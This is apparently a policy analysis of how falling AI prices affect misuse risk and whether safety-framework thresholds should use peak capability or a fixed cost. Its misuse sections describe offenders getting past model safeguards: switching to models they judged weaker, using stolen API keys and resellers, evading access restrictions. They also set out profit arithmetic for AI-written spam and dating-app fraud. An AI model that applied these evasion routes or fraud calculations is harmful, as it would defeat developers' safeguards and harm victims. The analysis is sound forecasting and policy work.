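In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) forecasts that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 will run on one RTX 5090 in about 18 months, near the end of 2027. If Osman is right, the hacking skill that GLM-5.2 shares with Claude Opus 4.6 will reach a home computer more than a year and a half after it first appeared, well outside Epoch AI's range. One forecast is weak evidence, but an enthusiast for local AI like Osman is unlikely to overestimate the delay.

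Memory became scarce and more expensive in 2026 as data centers bought up the supply. Memory limits the size of model a home computer can run, so the $2,500 figure is out of date and the lag may lengthen. Hosts also need memory, so their costs could fall more slowly too.

Home hardware was never cheaper than renting, though. At DeepSeek's April price, $2,500 buys about 8.9 billion output tokens from V4 Flash. A card that writes 35 tokens a second, roughly the speed Intelligibberish gives for Qwen 3.6 27B, would need eight years to produce as many. Handling several requests at once would shorten this, and electricity would add to the cost. For the extra money, the buyer of a card gets privacy. Higher memory prices therefore mainly affect people who are unwilling to let any host see their requests, since everyone else can still rent for less.

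## What records of misuse show about price as a barrier

Published records of misuse show little sign that token prices stopped anyone who had a valuable target. In the best-documented cases, offenders used some of the more expensive models on sale, and several paid nothing because they used stolen access. Price probably matters more for fraud that needs many thousands of cheap attempts, but this is hard to confirm because people deterred by cost leave no record.

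### Which models offenders used

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. The offenders included suspected state spies, extortion gangs, a lone political activist and a studio that made fake dating apps. They used Claude's small, medium and large models (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus). Anthropic found no misuse of its stronger Fable and Mythos models, apart from one case of distillation. Anthropic doesn't report what the offenders paid.

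Fable 5 had been on sale only since about June and has stronger safeguards against hacking. These are better explanations for avoiding it than price, though price is also a possible reason. Z.ai, which was collecting answers to train its own models, first tried to use Fable for hacking problems. When the safeguards spoiled the results, its employees switched to Opus 4.6 and another US company's top model, whose safeguards they judged to be weaker. A Russian-speaking extortion gang tried more than a dozen ways to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and all of them failed. Both groups wanted the best model they could get, and cost does not seem to have held either of them back.

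In AISI's tests, a long run with Opus cost about 70 times as much as one with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Offenders who cared mainly about token prices therefore had good reason to leave Claude altogether. Anthropic sees only those who stay, so its cases probably overstate how many offenders are willing to pay for quality.

The dating-app studio divided its work in a way that would save money. Claude wrote the fake people's messages, while a small model from another company suggested short replies for the studio's human workers to send.

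Records of misuse are less complete for other companies' models. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public list of reported attacks, includes five state-linked groups that used ChatGPT in early 2024 and one that used Google's Gemini for phishing in early 2025. In all six cases, the AI assisted a human rather than running the attack. The list names a model for only 119 of its 289 incidents, so it can't show whether offenders as a whole prefer cheap models.

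Even a record that names a model may name the wrong one. Anthropic accuses Moonshot of secretly forwarding almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days, while the customers thought they were using Kimi. Anthropic competes with Moonshot and has an interest in making this public. A group of fraudulent resellers sold cheap "Claude" access that connected customers to a different model. Someone who picks a cheap model may therefore be using an expensive one without knowing it, or the other way around.

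### Stolen and resold access

The list price is irrelevant to some offenders. The political activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, which let a program use a model at the account owner's expense, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targeted organizations. Members of an extortion gang used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack others. Resellers also buy stolen keys and use them until the credit runs out or the owner notices.

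Theft isn't always evidence that tokens cost too much. A stolen key provides free computing, but it can also be resold, and it makes the activity look like the owner's. Resellers offer discounts, but they also serve people in countries where Anthropic doesn't sell Claude. One reseller's account carried requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Such customers might well pay more than list price to stay hidden.

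Stealing access takes work, and the owner can cancel a key at any time. One gang member used ten rented servers to search 1.8 million mobile apps for exposed credentials. Falling prices still help the thief. A key with a $1,000 spending limit buys ten times as much work after a tenfold price cut. The owner is also less likely to notice a small bill. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's hardest network cost $168, which a company that spends thousands of dollars a day on AI could easily miss.

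### Whether incidents have risen

If price had been keeping many people from misusing AI, misuse should have grown as prices fell. The evidence on whether it did is mixed, and most of it is poor.

Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* compares two polls that Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos ran in June and September 2026. The polls show no detectable increase in the share of US adults who experienced a cyber incident after Claude Fable 5 launched. OpenAI also cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% between the two polls, at the end of July.

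How much this tells us depends on how small an increase the polls could detect. Epoch AI and Ipsos's October survey, described in Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026), had 2,015 respondents and used 90% confidence intervals. Two polls of that size would have about an 80% chance of detecting these increases, before any loss of precision from weighting:

| Share affected in June | Share affected in September | Increase |
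|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.5% | A quarter |
| 2% | 3.2% | More than half |

Polls like these would probably have detected a doubling of common incidents, but a rarer crime could have grown by a third without being detected. They also can't measure attacks on companies and governments, except where individuals hear about the consequences. Three months is also a short time for criminals to adopt a new tool.

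By contrast, the number of reported attacks has risen each year. *AI Hacking Incidents* lists 5 attacks for 2023, 27 for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to November 17. AI did some of the attack work itself in none of the 2024 incidents, 16% of those in 2025 and 45% of those in 2026. But the list counts published reports, and reporters and security firms have become much more interested in AI. Two or more independent publishers reported only 57 of the 289 incidents.

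The polls and the list can both be right, because documented AI-assisted attacks are a tiny part of the total. According to Clyde & Co's *AI-powered cyber threats* (2026), Verizon's latest annual data breach review covered more than 31,000 incidents. The 80 AI-assisted attacks listed for 2025 would be about 0.3% of that, so they could double or triple without changing the total much.

Some of the more dramatic figures are hard to use:

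- 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cyber incidents nearly tripled in six months as AI tools spread* (2026) repeats a social media post that cites an estimate by "Rand Group" of a rise from 3,500 incidents a year to almost 10,000. The post gives no method. Verizon's count is already three times the higher number, so the estimate must use a much narrower definition of an incident.
- The OECD's *AI-Driven Cyber Attacks Surge Globally, Increasing Harm to Organizations* (2026), an AI-written summary, has attacks rising 70% between 2023 and 2025, to 1,968 a week. That is probably an average per organization, and it includes attacks that made no use of AI.
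- Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Monday*, list events from a few weeks of November, including a loss of $6.34 billion in assets at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The list also includes a nationwide grounding of flights that they put down to a router upgrade, so it is not a list of attacks.

Fraud surveys are more careful but reveal little about change over time. AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (2026) found that 17% of US adults had been tricked into giving away money. Consumer Reports' *2026 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2026) also reports 17%, from a separate survey. These figures seem to cover people's whole lives, so even a sharp increase over the summer would barely change them. Insurance claims and police records would measure losses more directly, but a claim for a stolen payment often doesn't show whether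 the thief used AI.

Anthropic's records show misuse becoming more serious. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account from 0 to 100 on the user's intent and skill, the help the model could give, and the actual or potential harm. The share at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also included only accounts with enough detail to analyze.

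Models became both cheaper and more capable over that year, so the rise can't be attributed to price. A price cut on an unchanged model, such as Luna's in July, would be a better test. OpenAI could roughly estimate how much price matters by comparing the misuse it caught on Luna in the weeks before and after the cut, with Terra and Sol as controls.

Even that comparison would leave out anyone using a downloaded model, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has been available to download since November. If banned accounts become less common in 2027, it may be because offenders have moved to their own hardware.

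### What AI adds to the cost of a fraud

Margins can be thin when a crime depends on volume, as with spam email. For *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues infiltrated a network of hijacked computers that sent spam and tracked responses to advertisements for an online pharmacy. Almost 350 million messages led to 28 attempted purchases worth about $2,730, or $7.80 per million messages. Hiring someone to send a million messages cost a little under $80 at the time, so the business could hardly have been profitable for anyone who had to buy delivery at that price.

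Suppose a spammer now wants a model to write a different message for every recipient, using 500 input tokens and 200 output tokens each time. With the 2008 figures for delivery and sales, a million messages would cost:

| Model | Writing | Delivery | Improvement in sales needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $12,000 | $80 | About 1,550 times |
| GPT-6 Luna | $150 | $80 | 29 times |
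| A model ten times cheaper than Luna | $15 | $80 | 12 times |

Even with one of the cheapest models from a leading developer, writing would cost almost twice as much as delivery. Another tenfold price cut would make delivery the main expense, and further cuts would save spammers very little. The 2008 figures are old, and most spammers can avoid the writing cost by sending everyone the same text. But fractions of a cent matter in this kind of crime.

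In the more recent case of the dating apps, Anthropic found that Claude sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people over two weeks in April 2026, posing as more than 4,700 invented characters. Anthropic doesn't give the length of the messages. If each one used 3,000 input tokens and 100 output tokens, they would cost about $830 in total at the November prices of Claude Haiku 5.5, or 3 cents per person. At the prices of the most expensive general models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, they would cost about $66,000, or $2.64 per person. Whether the second figure is affordable depends on how much the average user spent in the apps, which isn't public.

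The studio also had costs that cheaper tokens can't reduce. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom it paid for messages, video calls and follows on social media. It needed them to take live video calls, which Claude couldn't do, and to make the other profiles more believable.

### When a tenfold price cut matters

These examples fit a simple formula. The expected profit from one target is

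profit = p × V − M − O

where p is the chance of success, V is what the offender keeps from a success, M is the cost of the model and O is every other cost. Here are three invented schemes before and after the model becomes ten times cheaper:

| Scheme | p × V | O | M | Profit per target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated fraud against individuals | 0.1% × $500 = $0.50 | $0.20 | $1.00, then $0.10 | −$0.70, then $0.20 |
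| The same fraud with paid human helpers | $0.50 | $2.00 | $1.00, then $0.10 | −$2.50, then −$1.60 |
| Extortion of a company | 1% × $1.5 million = $15,000 | $5,000 | $500, then $50 | $9,500, then $9,950 |

Across 100,000 targets, the price cut turns a $70,000 loss on the automated fraud into a $20,000 profit. The version with human helpers loses money at either price. The extortion scheme was already profitable, and the cut adds less than 5% to its profit. Its assumed payoff is $1.5 million, the low end of the $1.5 million to $2.5 million that the Russian-speaking gang demanded for one victim's data, though a victim might pay less than the gang demanded.

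In general, a tenfold price cut turns a loss into a profit only if the amount left after other costs, p × V − O, is between a tenth of M and M. Many low-value targets fall in that range, but very few high-value ones do. At Emberson and Roodman's average rate, prices fall tenfold in about 11 months, so even a crime at the bottom of the range can break even in less than a year.

There is a good argument that further price cuts hardly matter, because most of the saving comes from replacing human labor. The reply to Ord that used METR's data put the cost of current models at about 3% of what a person would cost for the same work. At that ratio, a job that takes $1,000 of skilled labor costs $30 with AI, and another tenfold cut, to $3, saves only $27 more. An offender who would go ahead at $3 but not at $30 must have very little to gain from each target.

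Anthropic also emphasizes the labor saving, but it draws a different conclusion about volume. It argues that more autonomous AI reduces attackers' costs while leaving their payoffs about the same, so targets that used to be marginal become worth attacking. For a gang with 100,000 possible victims, $27 per victim adds up to $2.7 million. This argument is compatible with the earlier one, which is about a single job rather than many.

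Cheap models also allow repeated attempts. Johnson (2026), in *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, quotes Albert Ziegler of XBOW, which sells automated security testing. Ziegler has seen cheaper models overtake the strongest ones on hacking tasks because testers can afford to run them for longer. This didn't work six months earlier, because the cheaper models strayed from the goal on long tasks. If Ziegler is right, price matters only once a cheap model is good enough to use the extra time.

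Johnson also uses a weak example to suggest that few people can afford large-scale searches with the best models. In an Anthropic experiment on 15 open-source projects, a coordinated team of agents found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 with 6.5 million. At $50 per million tokens, the output price of Claude Mythos 5.1, 27 million tokens cost $1,350. If the token count is per project rather than for the whole experiment, the total for all 15 is about $20,000, which most individuals couldn't afford but a successful gang could.

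The formula assumes that offenders want money. The political activist presumably didn't, and a terrorist wouldn't either. Their limit is their budget, so a price cut matters to them only if the attack used to cost more than they had. A fraudster who can't raise the money to start has the same limit. The automated fraud costs $120,000 for 100,000 targets before the price cut and $30,000 after it.

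### Skill, money laundering and laboratories

Skill used to be a major obstacle to hacking, but Anthropic's records suggest it has become a smaller one. Guru and colleagues found only a weak correlation, 0.28, between an account holder's technical skill and the other parts of the account's risk score. The measure of skill is rough because Claude graded it from users' requests. Many low-skilled users still got only limited help. Most accounts used Claude to prepare for attacks, for example by writing malicious software, and only 54 of the 832 accounts used it to move between machines inside a victim's network.

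In Anthropic's 2026 cases, people still chose the targets, reviewed what the AI had found and decided how to make money from it. They also needed servers, web addresses and accounts that could pass identity checks. AI helped set up some of these, but the offenders still had to rent or buy them.

Fraudsters also have to collect the money, and V in the formula is what remains after anyone who helps to move or launder it takes a share. If launderers take half, the automated fraud's expected payoff drops from 50 cents to 25 cents per target, and its 20-cent profit after the price cut becomes a 5-cent loss. Stricter checks on payments could therefore cancel out a tenfold fall in the price of AI for this kind of crime. Consumer Reports lists poorly regulated payment platforms among the causes of scam losses, along with the low cost of reaching people, which predates AI.

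In biology, tokens are a very small part of the cost. One of Anthropic's cases is a grant application for research on live orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox, at a state-linked laboratory. A user wrote all of it with Opus 5 in about an hour. If that took a million tokens at $50 per million, the tokens cost $50. The research would need the virus, a high-containment laboratory and trained staff, and the application described access to such facilities. Its stated aim was to weaken the virus in mice, but the same knowledge could help someone make a virus more dangerous.

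Two other cases, in state-supported programs, involved the computer-aided design of toxins, mostly presented as medical research. Anthropic doesn't regard its biology cases as evidence of an imminent threat. The people involved were professionals with institutional backing who were evading restrictions on who may use Claude, so a lower price would have changed little for them.

Price is not the main obstacle for novices either. Cheaper tokens can buy them more advice, but not a laboratory, materials or practical experience. Price could matter more for computer-aided design, where a model may have to generate and compare thousands of candidates. Someone would still have to make and test the promising ones, and cheaper tokens don't lower the cost of that work.

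## Whether threshold forecasts should track peak capability or capability at a fixed cost

Most capability thresholds describe what a model can help someone do, with no limit on what the help may cost, so they track peak capability. Peak capability is suited to decisions about safeguards before a release, but it gives little idea of how many people will have the ability or when. Forecasters can address both needs by estimating when a model will first cross the threshold and when that level of help will cost less than a stated sum.

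### Cost in the safety frameworks

The thresholds below come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the companies' own rules for deciding which models need extra precautions.

| Company | Ability | Who the user is | Limit on the AI's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Help with known biological or chemical weapons | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | None |
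| OpenAI | Attacks on well-protected systems | Not stated | None |
| Anthropic | Help with known biological or chemical weapons | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | None |
| Anthropic | Help with new biological or chemical weapons | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | None |
| Google | Help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons | "Low to medium resourced actors" | None |
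| Google | Help with serious cyberattacks | Not stated | None |
| Anthropic | Replacing all its own researchers | Anthropic | Within a factor of 5 of competitive cost |
| Google | Replacing any of its AI research teams | Google | Roughly the same total cost |

The weapons thresholds describe the user's skill or general wealth, and only the two research thresholds limit the price of the AI. This makes some sense, because a company will replace its researchers only if it can afford to run the AI all year, while a terrorist may need to succeed only once.

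A cost limit can also delay a threshold. Suppose a model could replace Anthropic's researchers at 25 times what they cost. It would miss the limit by a factor of five, and if prices fell 13-fold a year it would meet it about seven and a half months later. (Anthropic has a second trigger for this threshold, a doubling in the pace of AI progress, which has no cost limit.)

OpenAI considers cost when it chooses which dangers to track. A danger qualifies only if the same kind of attacker could not already cause the same harm with older tools, at the same scale and cost. A large enough drop in the cost of an attack could therefore put a danger on the list, but the framework's thresholds don't include a price. The wording may change, since OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

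Google, Anthropic and OpenAI don't treat a price cut as a reason for a new assessment. Google reassesses a new version of a model if it has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better. Anthropic publishes an extra analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed. OpenAI's examples of reasons for a new assessment include releasing a model's weights and letting customers retrain it. A new model that did the same dangerous work at a tenth of the price might not meet any of these conditions, though Anthropic would still have to cover it in the risk report it publishes every three to six months.

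### How hard testers have to push

Elicitation means trying to get a model to show everything it can do, for example by giving it better tools or more tokens. OpenAI tests with the most capable settings, the best supporting software and a version of the model that rarely refuses. It aims for the high end of what misusers could get out of the model, and treats the result as a lower bound. Google tries to use appropriate amounts of inference, and accepts that other people may push its models much harder than its own testers do. Anthropic writes that it can't yet give much detail in advance about which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

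At least 12 companies have frontier AI safety policies, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that seven of them cover elicitation. Under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), developers should match what misusers could realistically achieve and give testers enough computing power for long and repeated runs.

The Code and the three frameworks don't specify how much to spend on testing. The high end for a hacking task could be $60 or $60,000 per attempt. In AISI's tests, models were still improving when they reached their token limit, so two companies could follow the same rule, spend different amounts, and disagree about whether the same model had crossed the threshold.

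### Limits on training compute

Some laws sort models by the amount of computing used to train them, which a regulator can check without testing the model. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to the website TensorFeed, and it places its heaviest duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets both laws.

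A fixed limit of this kind weakens as training gets more efficient. At the 2.8-fold yearly gain that Gundlach and colleagues assume, an ability that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 3.6 × 10^25 in a year and 1.3 × 10^25 in two years, about an eighth of California's limit. Distillation makes it even easier to train a model with that ability below the limit.

The limits also don't account for inference. A model's training compute is the same whether a user uses 10 million tokens on a task or 50 million, but AISI's agents solved about 8% of their tasks only with the larger amount. An 80% fall in a model's price doesn't change its legal status either.

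Training compute is still a reasonable first filter for new peak capability, since Mertens and colleagues attribute most of the best models' performance to it. But it is close to useless for predicting when an ability becomes affordable.

### What the published forecasts predict

Forecasts already matter in OpenAI's and Google's frameworks. OpenAI wants extreme caution with any model that it expects to reach one of its "Critical" thresholds. Google sets earlier alert levels to warn it if a model might cross a threshold before the next assessment. Both measures concern the companies' own models, regardless of price.

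Public forecasts since April have mostly been about when other models would match Claude Mythos Preview. *How long until Mythos-level capability is generally available?*, published on the anonymous website Citizen Hacker, gives an 85% probability that downloadable (open-weight) models will match it in reasoning, software engineering and hacking before the end of 2026. The method, described in the site's *The Metric*, takes seven scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, and counts the days between the first leading model to reach each score and the first open-weight model to do so. That gap shrank from 440 days to 106.

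This is too little evidence for a confident forecast. The main trend line has only five or six points, and they measure software repair, one of the three abilities in the forecast. A 106-day wait from early April would have ended in late July, but Kimi K3, which came out that month, fell well short of the best US models on AISI's simulated company network.

Whether the forecast has come true depends on what counts as a match. Kimi K3.1 Pro kept up with Mythos 5 on network attacks, but nobody has published Kimi's results on browser exploits, where Mythos Preview's lead was clearest. A forecast question that named one test would have avoided this ambiguity.

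| Forecast | What it dates | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen Hacker | First downloadable model to match Mythos Preview | Not included |
| Cheng and colleagues | Wide availability of models as capable as Mythos Preview | Not included |
| Osman | A model as capable as GLM-5.2 running on one gaming card | The card, under $2,500 in 2025 |

The first two forecasts are about access, but a downloadable model can still cost far too much to run. Osman's is the closest to a fixed-cost forecast, though it fixes the price of the hardware rather than the cost per task.

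Epoch AI has estimated the average lag of open-weight models on its capability index at three months, and more recently at four. It equates three months to about 7 points on the index, similar to the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. An open-weight model only three months behind could therefore easily lack a dangerous ability that the leading model has.

### The case for peak capability

A developer has to choose its safeguards before release, when it can only guess what an ability will later cost. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* attributes the decision not to release the model generally to its large jump in capability. OpenAI made a similar judgment about GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its protections.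 It then gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking abilities.

A rule based on a small budget could have missed GPT-6 Astra. A typical run with the model on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network, cost $429, so it would have passed as safe under a limit of $100 per success. By November, the cost had fallen to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. Waiting for the capability to become cheap would have saved OpenAI a few months of work on safeguards, but it would have left no protection during that time against people who could spend $429.

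Price and capability can also improve together. In OpenAI's test on 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer output tokens.

States and rich criminal groups can afford peak capability, so the only date that matters for them is when a model first reaches the threshold at any price. That date also gives early warning of access by everyone else, since the price usually falls quickly afterward.

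Nobody can measure performance at unlimited cost, though, so a "peak" score is the score at whatever the testers were willing to spend. A forecaster who relied on a 10-million-token test would have missed Mythos Preview's full attacks on AISI's simulated company network and recorded the threshold crossing too late.

A sudden jump in peak capability can also mislead forecasts. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that Mythos Preview was far ahead of the earlier trend, and suggests that it may simply have been a larger model than its predecessors. If so, the jump may be temporary. It would also have mainly raised what a large budget can buy, because larger models generally cost more to run. A forecaster who applied the new peak trend to people with $100 would probably predict that they will reach a threshold sooner than they actually will.

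Forecasters can lose credibility when they warn early of harm that doesn't occur. Epoch AI mentions the argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks, yet no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. The argument is weaker than it sounds, because GPT-5.5 had safeguards and Mythos Preview's biggest lead was in building exploits. But it illustrates that high benchmark scores don't always lead to actual harm.

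### The case for a fixed cost

Suppose 100 groups would misuse an ability and can each spend $1 million, while 50,000 people would misuse it and can each spend $100. A forecast of peak capability shows when the 100 groups might get it. Police forces, banks and hospitals also need to know when the 50,000 people will, which requires a forecast of when the price will fall to $100.

Tracking capability at a fixed cost also fits the frameworks' wording better. OpenAI and Anthropic define their first weapons thresholds by what a model could do for someone with basic training. If testers spend $50,000 per attempt to get a result, it shows what the model can do for a well-funded laboratory, but a person with an undergraduate degree and ordinary savings might get much less from the model.

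The obvious weakness of a fixed-cost forecast is that its date depends on the budget chosen. Each tenfold increase in the budget brings the date forward by about 11 months if prices fall 13-fold a year, and by 17 months if they fall fivefold. Two forecasters who agree about everything else can therefore give dates two or three years apart if one picks $100 and the other $10,000. Forecasters would do better to publish dates for several budgets, such as $100 for an individual, $10,000 for a small gang and $1 million for the kind of team in Anthropic's second weapons threshold. Each should be a budget per success.

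Developers could also avoid a fixed-cost threshold by launching a model at a high price without the extra safeguards, then cutting the price later. Prices at the top of the range can drop within weeks, as they did after GPT-6 Astra's launch.

For this reason, companies should keep cost out of the misuse thresholds that trigger their safeguards. Forecasts don't have the same problem, because a forecaster who expects a price cut can include it.

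Most measurements of falling prices are based on exam questions and may not apply to dangerous tasks. They look roughly right for hacking, judging by how little it cost to complete the easier tasks with GLM-5.2. There is no comparable evidence for biology, so any precise date for when AI help with a weapon will become cheap is a guess. Testers could partly fix this by recording the cost of each success on tests of dangerous capabilities, then repeating those tests every few months with newer models.

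A low score under a $5 spending limit may mean that $5 is too little or, as Greenblatt pointed out, that the agent didn't know about the limit. A sensible design would use a high limit for most runs and record when each success occurred, then add some runs in which the agent knows it has only $5. Failure in the $5 runs should never count as evidence that a model lacks the ability to do the task.

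Price trends can also break, as they did on FrontierMath, and a shortage of memory chips or a minimum size for capable agents could slow the fall in prices. Forecasts of peak capability carry a similar risk, as Mythos Preview showed, but forecasts of capability at a fixed cost can be thrown off by an unexpected change in either capability or prices.

### One question in three forms

A typical forecast question might be "When will AI be able to break into a well-defended company network?" Two people could answer this years apart and both be right. Suppose instead that the test is an invented simulated network, harder than Zero Energy, and that a model passes if it succeeds in at least 5 of 10 attempts. The question can then take these forms:

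1. *Peak:* When will any model, released or not, first pass the test, whatever it costs?
2. *Fixed cost:* When will a publicly available model first pass it for less than $100 per success?
3. *Both:* When will a model first pass it, what will a success cost at that point, and how many months later will the cost fall below $100?

The dates and costs of the first success below are invented. The two slower rates of decline come from the measured range of 5- to 13-fold a year. The fastest, about 40-fold a year, is OpenAI's own estimate of how quickly the cost of a given level of intelligence has fallen, as reported in Particle.news' *OpenAI Warns of 'Potentially Catastrophic' Superintelligence Risk, Outlines Safety Push*.

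| | Early case | Middle case | Late case |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass at any price | March 2027 | September 2027 | September 2028 |
| Cost per success at that point | $300 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Yearly fall in cost | 40 times | 13 times | 5 times |
| Access delay | 4 months | 11 months | 34 months |
| First pass for less than $100 | July 2027 | August 2028 | July 2031 |

The forecast range is 18 months for peak capability and four years for capability at a fixed cost. The second range is wider because it combines the uncertainty about when a model first passes the threshold with uncertainty about the starting cost and how fast it falls.

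Four years is probably an overestimate, since the early case needs everything to happen fast and the late case needs everything to happen slowly. The starting cost and the first date are also linked. Suppose costs fall 13-fold a year, and testers are willing to pay $10,000 per success instead of $1,000. If the model needs only that extra spending, they would see the first pass 11 months sooner. The $100 date would not change, so the delay between the two would be 11 months longer. In that case, the fixed-cost date is more stable than the first-pass date because it doesn't depend on how much testers will spend.

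This stops being true when more spending can't produce the ability, as with Claude Opus 4.6 and working exploits. Both dates then depend on when a better model arrives.

The third form becomes more useful once a model has passed. If a model first passes in September 2027 at $1,000 per success, the only remaining unknown is how fast that cost will fall, and the date it reaches $100 falls between April 2028 and February 2029, a range of ten months instead of four years. A forecaster who asked only the second question could make the same update, but if the forecast turned out wrong, nobody could tell whether the mistake was about ability or price.

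Zero Energy is a real case where the forms give different answers:

| Question about Zero Energy | Answer |
|---|---|
| First solved at any price | Fall 2026, by GPT-6 Astra |
| First solved for less than $500 | The same time |
| First solved for less than $100 | Two to four months after GPT-6.2 Astra, if costs fall between 13-fold and fivefold a year |
| First solved by an open-weight model | Not yet; January to April 2027 if the lag stays at four to seven months |

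With a budget of $500, forecasting both dates would have added nothing. AISI had turned off the GPT-6 models' safeguards for the test, so the wait for an open-weight model, which is longer, matters more for most misusers. A fixed-cost question about misuse should therefore specify a model that the user can run without the developer's safeguards. Otherwise the forecast may give a date when the ability is cheap but safeguards still block it.

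### Which decision needs which date

Planning for safeguards before release should use the date when peak capability is forecast to reach the threshold, based on tests by people who spend generously. Protections take weeks or months to build, and OpenAI requires them during development for a model at the Critical level. A forecast that is too early causes some delay, but if it is too late, a dangerous model is already running.

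The open-weight date also matters to developers. OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if another company releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must then acknowledge the change publicly, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other company. Google also considers what other public models can do. The release of a rival model without comparable safeguards could therefore weaken the safeguards on closed models as well.

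People who defend software and networks mainly need to know the gap between the two dates, because that is how long they have to find and fix flaws before the number of attackers grows. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners for this purpose. *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, a post on the AI blog Interconnects, summarizes a common fear that the world's digital infrastructure won't be ready when an open-weight equivalent of Mythos arrives. The post objects that this turns many unknowns into one simple policy, and that restricting open models could itself weaken cybersecurity.

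Defenders can check this fear against a forecast of the gap. If hospitals take nine months to install a set of patches and the gap is 11 months, starting early lets them finish in time. If the gap is four months, they need some other protection, such as taking the vulnerable systems offline. Since being late is much worse than being early, defenders should plan for the short end of the forecast range.

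Limits on open-weight release need to account for costs further into the future, because a developer can't recall weights once people have copied them. The cost of running a given released model falls slowly. If a task costs $10,000 on that model and only hardware improves, at 1.43-fold a year, the task will still cost about $4,900 two years later. Better software for running the model would lower this somewhat. If the lowest cost of doing the task on any model fell 13-fold a year, it would be about $59 after two years, mostly because of newer models.

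Blocking one release therefore helps only until someone else publishes a model that is about as good. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that if the US banned open models above a compute limit, another country would eventually train and release them, and they would enter the US market with less oversight. If that took four months, the delay might be worth having if defenders were in the middle of a large round of patching. A government weighing such a limit should ask forecasters when they expect the ability to cost less than $100 without safeguards, both if the release goes ahead and if it doesn't.
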